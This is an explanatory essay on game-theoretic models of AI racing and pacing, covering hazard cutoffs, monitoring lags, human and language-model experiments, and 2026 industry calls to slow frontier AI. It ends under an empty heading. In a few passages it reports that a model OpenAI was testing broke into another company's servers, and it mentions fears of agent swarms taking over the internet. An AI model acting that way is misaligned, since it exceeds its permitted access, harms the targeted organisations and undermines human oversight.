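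The events of 2026 offer an early and ambiguous test of this argument. In July, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company's servers, as Audrey Tang (2026) recounts in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*. Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the American government to support international cooperation on the pace of AI development. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to inspect their work. This sequence doesn't prove that the break-in caused the letter or the promises, and neither required a company to slow down. But Tan's remedies need outside inspection, among other things, because a regulator can't penalise an uncertified deployment it doesn't know about.

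## A race over time: Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing

In Tan's game, the first deployment ends the contest, so the other player never gets to respond. But AI companies release one model after another, and each can speed up or slow down in response to its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), economists at MIT and Columbia University, model such a race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would keep AI development at a safe pace without a treaty or a regulator.

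### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. Racing means developing at speed 1. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. The threshold stands for the most capable AI that people know how to handle, given the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions. Going slow here means pacing, which is developing at speed g so that the more capable firm stays on the threshold. A firm can also pause and start again later.

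No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster may happen at any time. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters arrive, may jump when the leader crosses the threshold and may rise as the leader moves further above it. A constant hazard of 0.9 per year means a 59% chance of disaster in the first year. Only the leader's capability matters, so a second firm close behind adds no danger. Pausing doesn't end the danger immediately, because a system above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

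In the model, a disaster ends both firms' profits for good and does them no other harm. The disaster therefore needn't kill anyone, since an accident that led governments to shut down the industry permanently would cost the firms as much as extinction. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to society.

A firm's profit at any moment is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. When a firm races, its own progress makes its profit grow at rate α. When its rival races, the rival's progress reduces that growth by β. In the paper's examples α is 2 and β is 1, and in the main one g is 0.5. A firm's profit then grows at these rates:

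| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Firm races** | 1.5 | 1 |

Racing adds 1 to a firm's own growth whatever its rival does. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains only 0.5, because each firm's racing partly offsets the other's. If there were no danger, the game would be a deadlock.

### The effective hazard and its two cutoffs

A hazard of 0.9 lowers the growth rate of a firm's expected profit by 0.9, because the firm becomes steadily less likely to be earning anything. So a firm can compare the hazard racing brings with the growth it adds.

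The hazard may rise during a race, which makes the comparison harder. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make a race starting on the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the true, possibly rising, hazard. If profit starts at 1, grows at rate G and faces a constant hazard λ, and the firm discounts the future at rate r, the whole stream is worth

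1 / (r − G + λ).

With r = 3, as in the paper's example, joint pacing is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4. Joint racing with an effective hazard of 0.9 is worth 1 / (3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345.

The main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the growth each firm gains if both race instead of pacing. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth a firm gains by racing when its rival's behaviour is fixed.

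| Effective hazard | In the example | Is universal racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | No | Yes |

"Equilibrium" has a stricter meaning here than in the one-off games. Each firm follows a rule that depends only on the two capabilities and the safety threshold, and that rule must be its best reply from every position, even those the firms would never reach. Economists call this a Markov perfect equilibrium. The theorem covers these two patterns of behaviour and doesn't rule out others in the top range.

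Pacing fails below the lower cutoff because a firm that starts level on the threshold and races forever gets at least the value of joint racing. A slower rival would only increase that firm's profit. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, neither firm will accept pacing.

The cutoffs are in the same units as profit growth, so firms in a fast-growing industry will hold back only if the hazard is very large. Suppose racing adds 40 percentage points a year to a firm's own growth, a racing rival takes away 20, and g is 0.5. Pacing is then possible only if the effective hazard is at least 10% a year. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade comes to little more than 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. That is far below the 10% cutoff, although disaster in this model includes much more than extinction.

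### Pacing when the rival can respond

Suppose two firms both start at the threshold and each has to commit to racing forever or pacing forever. This version isn't in the paper, but the formula above gives the payoffs if the hazard above the threshold is constant.

| Hazard | R (both pace) | T (race alone) | P (both race) | S (pace alone) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock |
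| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.222 | Stag hunt |

So the middle range, where the theorem allows both racing and pacing, is a prisoner's dilemma if firms can't respond to each other. Pacing is possible there only because they can respond. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. If one firm breaks away from joint pacing, its rival therefore starts racing immediately, and the firm that broke away gets 0.345 instead of the 0.417 it would get if its rival kept pacing. Joint pacing is worth 0.4, so the firm does better to keep pacing.

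The firms can also use a grim trigger, threatening to race forever once either firm races. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a racing rival in that range. In RAND's repeated game, the threat weakened as AGI approached. It does not weaken in this model because no final prize ends the contest.

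The paper illustrates the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9. One firm is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is slightly behind at 0.10. If both race from the start, the leader gets 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit. If the leader instead paces until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing and forces it to race again, the leader gets 0.3396. The short period of safety is worth less to the leader than the lead it gave up.

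The same slowdown is worth about 0.370 if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up. A leader that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces can find out by pacing, then go back to racing if the rival doesn't slow down. On these figures, the leader should try this if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to join in. The threshold is low because the leader loses so little if the rival doesn't.

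The bigger its lead, the more the leader gives up in the trial. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader does better to keep racing when its rival would need more than about 0.6 units of time to catch up, even if the rival is certain to pace afterwards. In Roussel and colleagues' game, by contrast, a lead made the leader more willing to pause, because it usually won the race anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival closes the whole gap.

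Whether the firms pause also depends on how far they have already passed the threshold. Two equally advanced firms slightly above it will pause until safety catches up. If that would take more than about 0.12 units of time, they keep racing, because pausing would mean giving up growth while still living with the danger throughout the wait. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before a dangerous system exists than after.

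Cooperation between firms doesn't necessarily keep AI safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms are patient enough and profit enough from their own progress, both may earn more by taking turns to race than by pacing. Each firm waits while the other races, knowing that its own turn will come. The firms accept some risk of disaster because they weigh it only against their own profits, and the public has no say.

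### When a leader gains by slowing down alone

Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold does better to pace for a while, even if it knows that its rival will race forever. For the same two firms, but with an effective hazard of 1.5, the leader gets about 0.286 if it races and about 0.307 if it paces until its rival draws level and then races.

While the leader paces, the most capable system is one that people can handle, and the follower's system is weaker. The leader can remove all the danger by itself until the follower catches up. It gives up growth of 1 during that time, but avoiding the hazard is worth more. Universal racing is not an equilibrium because it would require the leader to race even in this position.

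This doesn't make racing a dominated strategy. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't remove the danger by slowing down, because the rival's system will pass the threshold anyway. In the bottom row of the last table, pacing alone is worth 0.222 and racing back is worth 0.286. The same is true of a firm that is behind. So if two firms start level and each is convinced that the other will race forever, both do best by racing. This is a stag hunt. With a constant hazard of 1.5, a firm that had to commit to pacing or racing would pace only if it thought its rival was at least about 49% likely to pace.

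A firm that doesn't have to commit itself has another option. If it pauses, its rival becomes the leader and has its own reason to slow down, since a disaster would end the rival's profits too. Fudenberg and Koh use this to derive a minimum payoff that each firm can secure by pausing, whatever equilibrium the two are in. A very risky race would leave the firms with less than this minimum, so the minimum limits the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit covers equilibria in which firms respond to everything that has happened, but it holds only if safety advances at more than half the speed of a race and firms discount the future at a rate above α.

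### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms then give up less growth by pacing. With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.9, firms can't sustain pacing if g is below 0.1. Both pacing and universal racing are equilibria if g is between 0.1 and 0.55. Universal racing is no longer an equilibrium if g is above 0.55.

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because a race pulls ahead of safety more slowly. This second effect works against the first. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first is at least as strong, provided that the hazard doesn't rise at an increasing rate as the distance grows. But universal racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances. In the example with r = 3, suppose the hazard is k times the distance above the threshold. At g = 0.5,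 pacing requires k to be at least about 2.9, and universal racing stops being an equilibrium only when k exceeds about 7.5. As g approaches 1, these figures fall towards 2 and 4.

Patience helps for a similar reason. When the hazard rises over time, a race is almost safe at first and most dangerous later, so an impatient firm discounts most of the danger. If k is about 6.4 and r rises from 3 to 10, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.33, and pacing becomes impossible. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

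A higher hazard also favours pacing, so some safety research can encourage racing. Research that only makes it less deadly to be above the threshold lowers the hazard and makes racing more attractive, whereas research that raises the threshold faster makes pacing easier. In the example with g = 0.5, two firms might pace together when the hazard is 1.5. If research cut the hazard to 0.4, they would no longer pace, and they could end up in a race with some danger instead of on a path with none.

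*Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues' model of states that can learn by waiting, describes the same problem and calls it risk compensation. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and may advance to the next level in any period. It can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the top level can deploy the technology without risk of disaster.

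In one numerical example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the rivalry is fairly mild and one state is a step ahead. If the most powerful version available has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it immediately. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can be willing to wait, and above 20% the leader can be too. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore end the waiting and could raise the total chance of disaster. Further improvements below 17% lower that total again. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold safety results from rival powers until the results would reduce the danger substantially.

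In both models, nobody chooses how fast safety improves. The threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises at speed g whether the firms race, pace or pause. In practice, a firm might raise g by moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which would give it a further reason to slow down. But a slowdown might lower g if safety researchers need to study more advanced systems to make progress. With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing could continue if g fell from 0.5 to 0.2, but not if it fell to 0.05.

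### Models that a rival cannot see

In the version described so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only at deployment, when the model also begins to earn money and create risk.

A firm that cheats can race for the whole lag while its rival, unaware, continues to pace. When the rival notices and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead that the rival can't close unless the cheater slows down. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

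Below the lower cutoff, firms can't sustain pacing, however short the lag is. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it however long the lag is, since neither would want to race alone even if its rival never found out. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. The table gives the longest lag that works in the example with a constant hazard, with time measured in years.

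| Hazard | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 2 months |
| 0.8 | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 7 months |
| 1 or more | Any |

The exact numbers of months mean little, because r = 3 implies that a firm values a dollar of profit a year from now at five cents. If r were 1.1, and the same dollar worth 33 cents, firms could sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.9 with a lag of more than two years. The sharp rise between hazards of 0.6 and 0.9 is more informative, because it implies that firms that see only a moderate danger need to watch each other almost in real time.

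Firms may therefore gain by letting outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an evaluator that works inside the company and tracks its internal progress, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. This would make pacing possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it, because joint racing from a level start remains an equilibrium whatever the lag. A company that is ahead may also tolerate a longer lag. As Gan observes in the model of a pause between two countries, a lead gives the leader time to respond because the follower must first close the gap.

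The assumption that a model is harmless until release is doubtful. The OpenAI model that broke into another company's servers in July 2026 was still in testing. If unreleased models are dangerous too, outside evaluators are needed to detect the danger as well as the cheating.

### When a firm cannot tell that its rival has stopped

Delay can also keep a firm from seeing that its rival has stopped racing. A companion paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that race until they decide to stop for good. The danger disappears once both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes much beyond the point where the hazard outweighs the profit from further progress, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

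If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground to its rival, which keeps racing and so prolongs the danger. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain to occur eventually. In the paper's example, where a disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average, the average delay must exceed 15 units for racing forever to be an equilibrium. The threshold is this high because two firms that have both stopped have future profits worth 10 times their current profit rate, compared with about 1.2 times if both race forever.

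With faster news, the firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first. Both may therefore hold out and keep racing for a while past the sensible stopping point. Quicker detection reduces what a firm gains by holding out, which shortens this dangerous period.

Faster news can nevertheless do harm if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Suppose it thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the rival is rational. In the paper's example, the outcomes are:

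| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | Possible outcomes for two rational firms |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units of time | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units | Both race forever |
| Less than about 0.6 units | Both may stop at once, and racing forever is no longer certain |

When news of a rival's actions is slow, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop today may as well stop today too, because waiting for proof would take too long. When news is somewhat faster, a firm loses little by waiting for proof, so each keeps racing until it sees the other stop, and neither stops. A firm is better off stopping first only when news is faster still, in the hope that a rational rival will quickly follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave both sides worse off, although a large one would help.

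Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the danger remains after firms stop. A firm then looks only at how much more danger further progress would add. If the danger is severe but no longer rising, the firm gains nothing by stopping. A higher level of permanent danger can prolong the race, because firms that expect to lose everything soon have little left to protect.

### Other firms and other estimates

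In both papers the two firms agree on the hazard. If they disagree, the less worried firm may race regardless, as in the earlier models, and the threat of renewed racing can't deter it. In the main example, a firm that puts the effective hazard at 0.4 thinks joint racing is worth about 0.417 and joint pacing only 0.4, so it prefers that both race. The firms would also have to agree on where the safety threshold is. A firm that thinks the threshold is higher than its rival does may believe it is pacing while its rival thinks it is racing.

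A third firm could make pacing harder even if all three agreed about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's argument about stopping for good extends to more firms if every firm can observe the others. Each firm that stops knows the rest will notice, and the last one left prefers to stop too. They don't extend the pacing model this way, and in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors made the race riskier. A newcomer far behind has little reason to wait for the leaders, who would have to wait for it under the pacing strategy.

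## How people and AI models play race games in experiments

The models so far show what a sensible player would do with given payoffs. Real players may calculate differently, or care about things the payoffs leave out, so researchers have had people, and more recently AI models, play games of this kind.

### A race between two imaginary companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. The game builds on evolutionary models by Han and colleagues, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population of players. In every round, both players choose at the same time between going slow with safe development, which moves their company forward one step, and racing with unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps and pays more straight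 away. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie share them. But the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback rises with the share of rounds in which the winner chose the unsafe option, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser always keeps the points it earned along the way.

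The table gives one player's average payoff in points if each player sticks to one move for the whole race. The last column shows how often the 338 participants, who were free to switch, chose the unsafe move after the first round.

| Maximum risk | R (both go slow) | T (race alone) | P (both race) | S (go slow alone) | Game | Belief threshold | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None | 64.0% |
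| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56.4% |

With these payoffs, the maximum risk should strongly affect what players choose. At 10%, two players who race do slightly better than two who go slow. At 90%, a player should go slow even if it thinks its rival is only 3% likely to do the same. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma at maximum risks between about 13% and 51%, but the experiment didn't test any in that range. In the researchers' evolutionary model, if players strongly favour strategies with higher payoffs, almost all choices are unsafe at 10% and 60%, and almost none are at 90%.

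The participants' choices hardly changed with the level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more safe choices at a 90% risk than at 60%, but found no difference. Unsafe choices were about eight percentage points more common at 10%. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

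One reason may be that players can switch moves during the race. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win. In a nine-round race, that round carries only a 10% risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Always playing safe is therefore a poor strategy at every risk level. When the maximum risk is 90%, the stable strategy in the researchers' analysis is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move.

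Many participants seemed to respond to their rivals. The odds that a player chose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. But some pairs may have been keener to race than others. In the researchers' preplanned analysis, which allows for this, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people race, is weaker. When both players had just gone slow, the one further ahead was somewhat less likely to race next, but this result was only just statistically significant. When both had just raced, the estimates pointed the other way. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to Roussel and colleagues' prediction that a player who is behind is more inclined to race than one who is ahead.

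A more basic limit of the experiment as evidence about AI is that the setback falls only on the winner, so the game does not test how people behave when a catastrophe would ruin both sides. In most of the earlier models, a player who goes slow can still die from its rival's AI, but here the loser is safe. At 90%, a player can even score more by losing. Two players who always race average 6.8 points each, but if one of them instead goes slow in the first round and then races, that player stays half a step behind, avoids the setback and averages 16.6.

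### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported how seven language models played the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5 nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The table shows this share at each level of risk for five of the models, which each played ten races per level. The figures for people are from the previous table.

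| Unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose the unsafe move 22% and 33% of the time. Opus raced on nearly every move at 10% and on almost none at 90%, and its average implies that it mostly held back at 60% too. This is the best pattern for two players who always make the same move, because racing together beats going slow together only at 10%. A model playing its own copy can more or less count on both making the same move, but two rival companies can't.

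A model can also match people's average rate of unsafe choices without playing as they do. GPT-5.4 nano chose unsafe about as often as people, but its choices depended little on its rival's. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's choices, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. Individual people also ranged from almost never racing to almost always racing, while most of the models stayed within a much narrower range.

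A model's instructions could change its behaviour almost completely. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive in six ways, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points between the two extremes, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk, by contrast, were tested before the game and barely predicted how they would play.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension only in another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. So a low rate of unsafe choices doesn't show that a model weighed the danger and chose the safe option because of it.

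### How often people reach the better outcome

Older experiments used simpler games, closer to the stag hunts in the earlier models. Players in these games can't get ahead of one another. They only have to decide whether they trust each other enough to cooperate, which corresponds to going slow.

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports discouraging early results from a game in which each member of a group chooses how much effort to make, and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort in the group. All of them do best if everyone makes the greatest effort, but play quickly settled on the least. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) links this pattern to the players' uncertainty about one another. The game resembles a slowdown among many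 developers that a single racer can spoil.

Pairs of players often do better. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled data on 970 people from eight stag hunt experiments. The participants changed partners between rounds and couldn't talk beforehand. The table groups the games by belief threshold and gives the range of their averages where several games had similar thresholds.

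| Belief threshold | Share cooperating in round 8 |
|---|---|
| 33% | 96–100% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 67–69% | 53–90% |
| 75% | 0–56% |
| 80% | 13–71% |
| 88% | 0% |

People cooperated less when cooperation required more trust, as the theory suggests. But they didn't simply follow risk dominance, which would predict mutual defection in every game with a threshold above 50%. If governments behaved like these participants, restraint would have good prospects in the RAND example with a threshold of 40%. In Grace's example, with a threshold of 80%, the result could be either restraint or a race.

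Groups that played the same game differed widely in how much they cooperated. In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001), eight groups of eight people played one game with a threshold of 80%. By the eighth round, one member of the least cooperative group was still cooperating, compared with seven in the most cooperative group. Shared habits may explain some of this difference. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) found that people who played a series of similar stag hunts settled on the better equilibrium when a convention emerged among them.

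Battalio and colleagues also varied how much a player lost by guessing wrong. After rescaling, the payoffs in the game just described are R = 5, T = 4, P = 0 and S = −4. In another of their games, T is −5 and S is −40. The threshold is 80% in both, but either mistake loses a player ten times as much in the second. In Dal Bó and colleagues' data, 55% of players cooperated in the eighth round of the first game and 31% in the eighth round of the second.

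The second game also makes cooperating riskier relative to defecting, so higher stakes may not be the cause. Its payoff from cooperating varies by 45 points and its payoff from defecting by 5, compared with 9 and 4 in the first game. A later experiment, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, found that higher stakes made no difference when the ratio between these ranges stayed constant, while changing the ratio had a large effect. A more dangerous AI race therefore needn't produce more restraint if being left behind also becomes much worse.

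### The same danger as different games

In experiments like these, researchers fix the payoffs and observe what players do. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead tested how AI models respond when the same kind of danger appears in different games. They had a language model write scenarios based on a public catalogue of AI risks. Each risk that involved several parties became an average of three different games, such as a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of chicken.

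In a benchmark of 1,535 scenarios, each of 15 AI models, most of them from 2025, advised both sides. In one prisoner's dilemma, the defence minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 advised accepting the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast advised deploying them quickly. The table shows how often selected models chose the option that was best for the two sides together, which means cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

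| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash plays closest to the textbook strategy, usually defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in the stag hunt. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, even though cooperation is never the better selfish move in the prisoner's dilemma. A player's choices are therefore poor evidence of which game it is playing. We also can't use the benchmark to determine which game the real AI race is, because its creators assigned the payoffs.

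The models' willingness to cooperate also depended on how the dilemma was presented. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories also made most models more selfish. A model used as an adviser may therefore recommend restraint in a scenario about autonomous weapons but racing when given the same choice as a table of payoffs.

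Cobben and colleagues then told six of the models that the two sides had a way to coordinate. Without one, the models made the jointly best choice 62% of the time. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised that share the most, by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only three.

In the game of chicken, models did worse when they could exchange messages or sign contracts. Both sides refused to give way in 6% of cases with neither option, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. The rate rose because models that expected the other side to give way often pressed on.

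## The 2026 calls to pace frontier AI: what developers say they would do

Researchers can't set the payoffs of a real AI company as they can in an experiment. But during 2026 the heads of several companies said publicly that AI development should slow down, and some of their statements are relevant to the two questions that identify a game. A developer that would slow down if its rivals did has the preferences of a stag hunter, while one that would race even then is in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. A developer in any of the three games could refuse to slow down while its rivals raced, so that refusal doesn't show which game it is in.

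### From the June proposal to the September endorsements

In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, said they wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems (Quartz, 2026). Clark told CNN that his position was like driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake. He and Favaro thought AI might soon be able to design its own successors, which they called full recursive self-improvement.

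On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, but did not ask for a pause itself.

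Employees of frontier AI labs wrote in an open letter that the world "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" (quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They therefore expect developers to race if rivals race, but they don't say what their own employers would do if rivals slowed down. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

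On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and within nine hours leaders of three rival companies had endorsed it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes their replies. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. These remarks imply that a joint slowdown would be better than a joint race, which rules out deadlock. They don't show whether any of the three would slow down alone, or keep going if everyone else slowed down.

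### What Amodei would do alone and with others

Amodei's essay goes into much more detail. Going slow here means what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls pacing. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps:

- Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
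- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

Anthropic would open itself to inspection even if no other developer did, but most of the slowdown depends on others. Amodei also thinks that if China doesn't slow down, democracies can slow only enough to use up their lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed any further.

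He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If Chinese developers were eight months behind, his rule would allow at most eight months of that, and the rest would require an agreement with China. Using up the whole lead would also leave the two sides level. In Roussel and colleagues' game, level rivals need to trust each other, while a clear leader and a laggard may not.

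He doesn't say directly whether he would race if everyone else were going slow, but his account of the danger suggests he would not. He was alarmed by the July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he wants every company to behave as if the July incident had been its own. If one careless company can endanger everybody, racing alone is much less attractive, and the game may well be a stag hunt.

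Amodei also says he didn't support a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. In the race games, a mutual slowdown in 2023 had drawbacks and almost no benefit, which made the game a deadlock. The game has changed since then because a year of safety research now improves safety more.

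In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, which wouldn't apply if they stopped too. But he also expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely, and both would still count against a stop that everyone joined. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, and he sets no condition about what rivals do.

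The table sets out what each of them has said.

| Speaker | If rivals keep racing | If rivals slow down too | Games that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, on pacing | Outside evaluators and short delays, within the lead over China | Slow down, with verification | Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma |
| Amodei, on stopping | Keep developing, unless safe AI looks impossible | Stopping is still undesirable | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |
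| Signatories of the July letter | Pressure not to slow down | They want the option | Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma |
| Altman, Hassabis and Musk | No answer | They endorse pacing in general | Any except deadlock |

The first row includes the prisoner's dilemma because Amodei asks for legislation, which players would need in a prisoner's dilemma but might not need in a stag hunt.

A more ordinary reason to involve the government is that competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American antitrust law might prevent such an agreement, and Amodei also writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. On 4 September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a statement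 published by the New York State Assembly (2026). A company that failed to do so might have been unwilling, or its lawyers might have been concerned about the legal risk.

### Can one careful company pull the others along?

Amodei thinks a company's choice affects its rivals' choices. His "Race to the Top" is a theory of how one company's good practice spreads to others. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

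If Amodei is right, a company that slows down alone loses less than the models assume, because slowing down attracts talented people, and its rivals are more likely to follow. But he gives no example of a company that slowed down because Anthropic had. Publishing a safety method or letting in an evaluator is a much smaller sacrifice for a rival than delaying a product, so rivals may adopt these practices without slowing down. Amodei also concedes that a company has more influence over the others when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

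### What the companies have done

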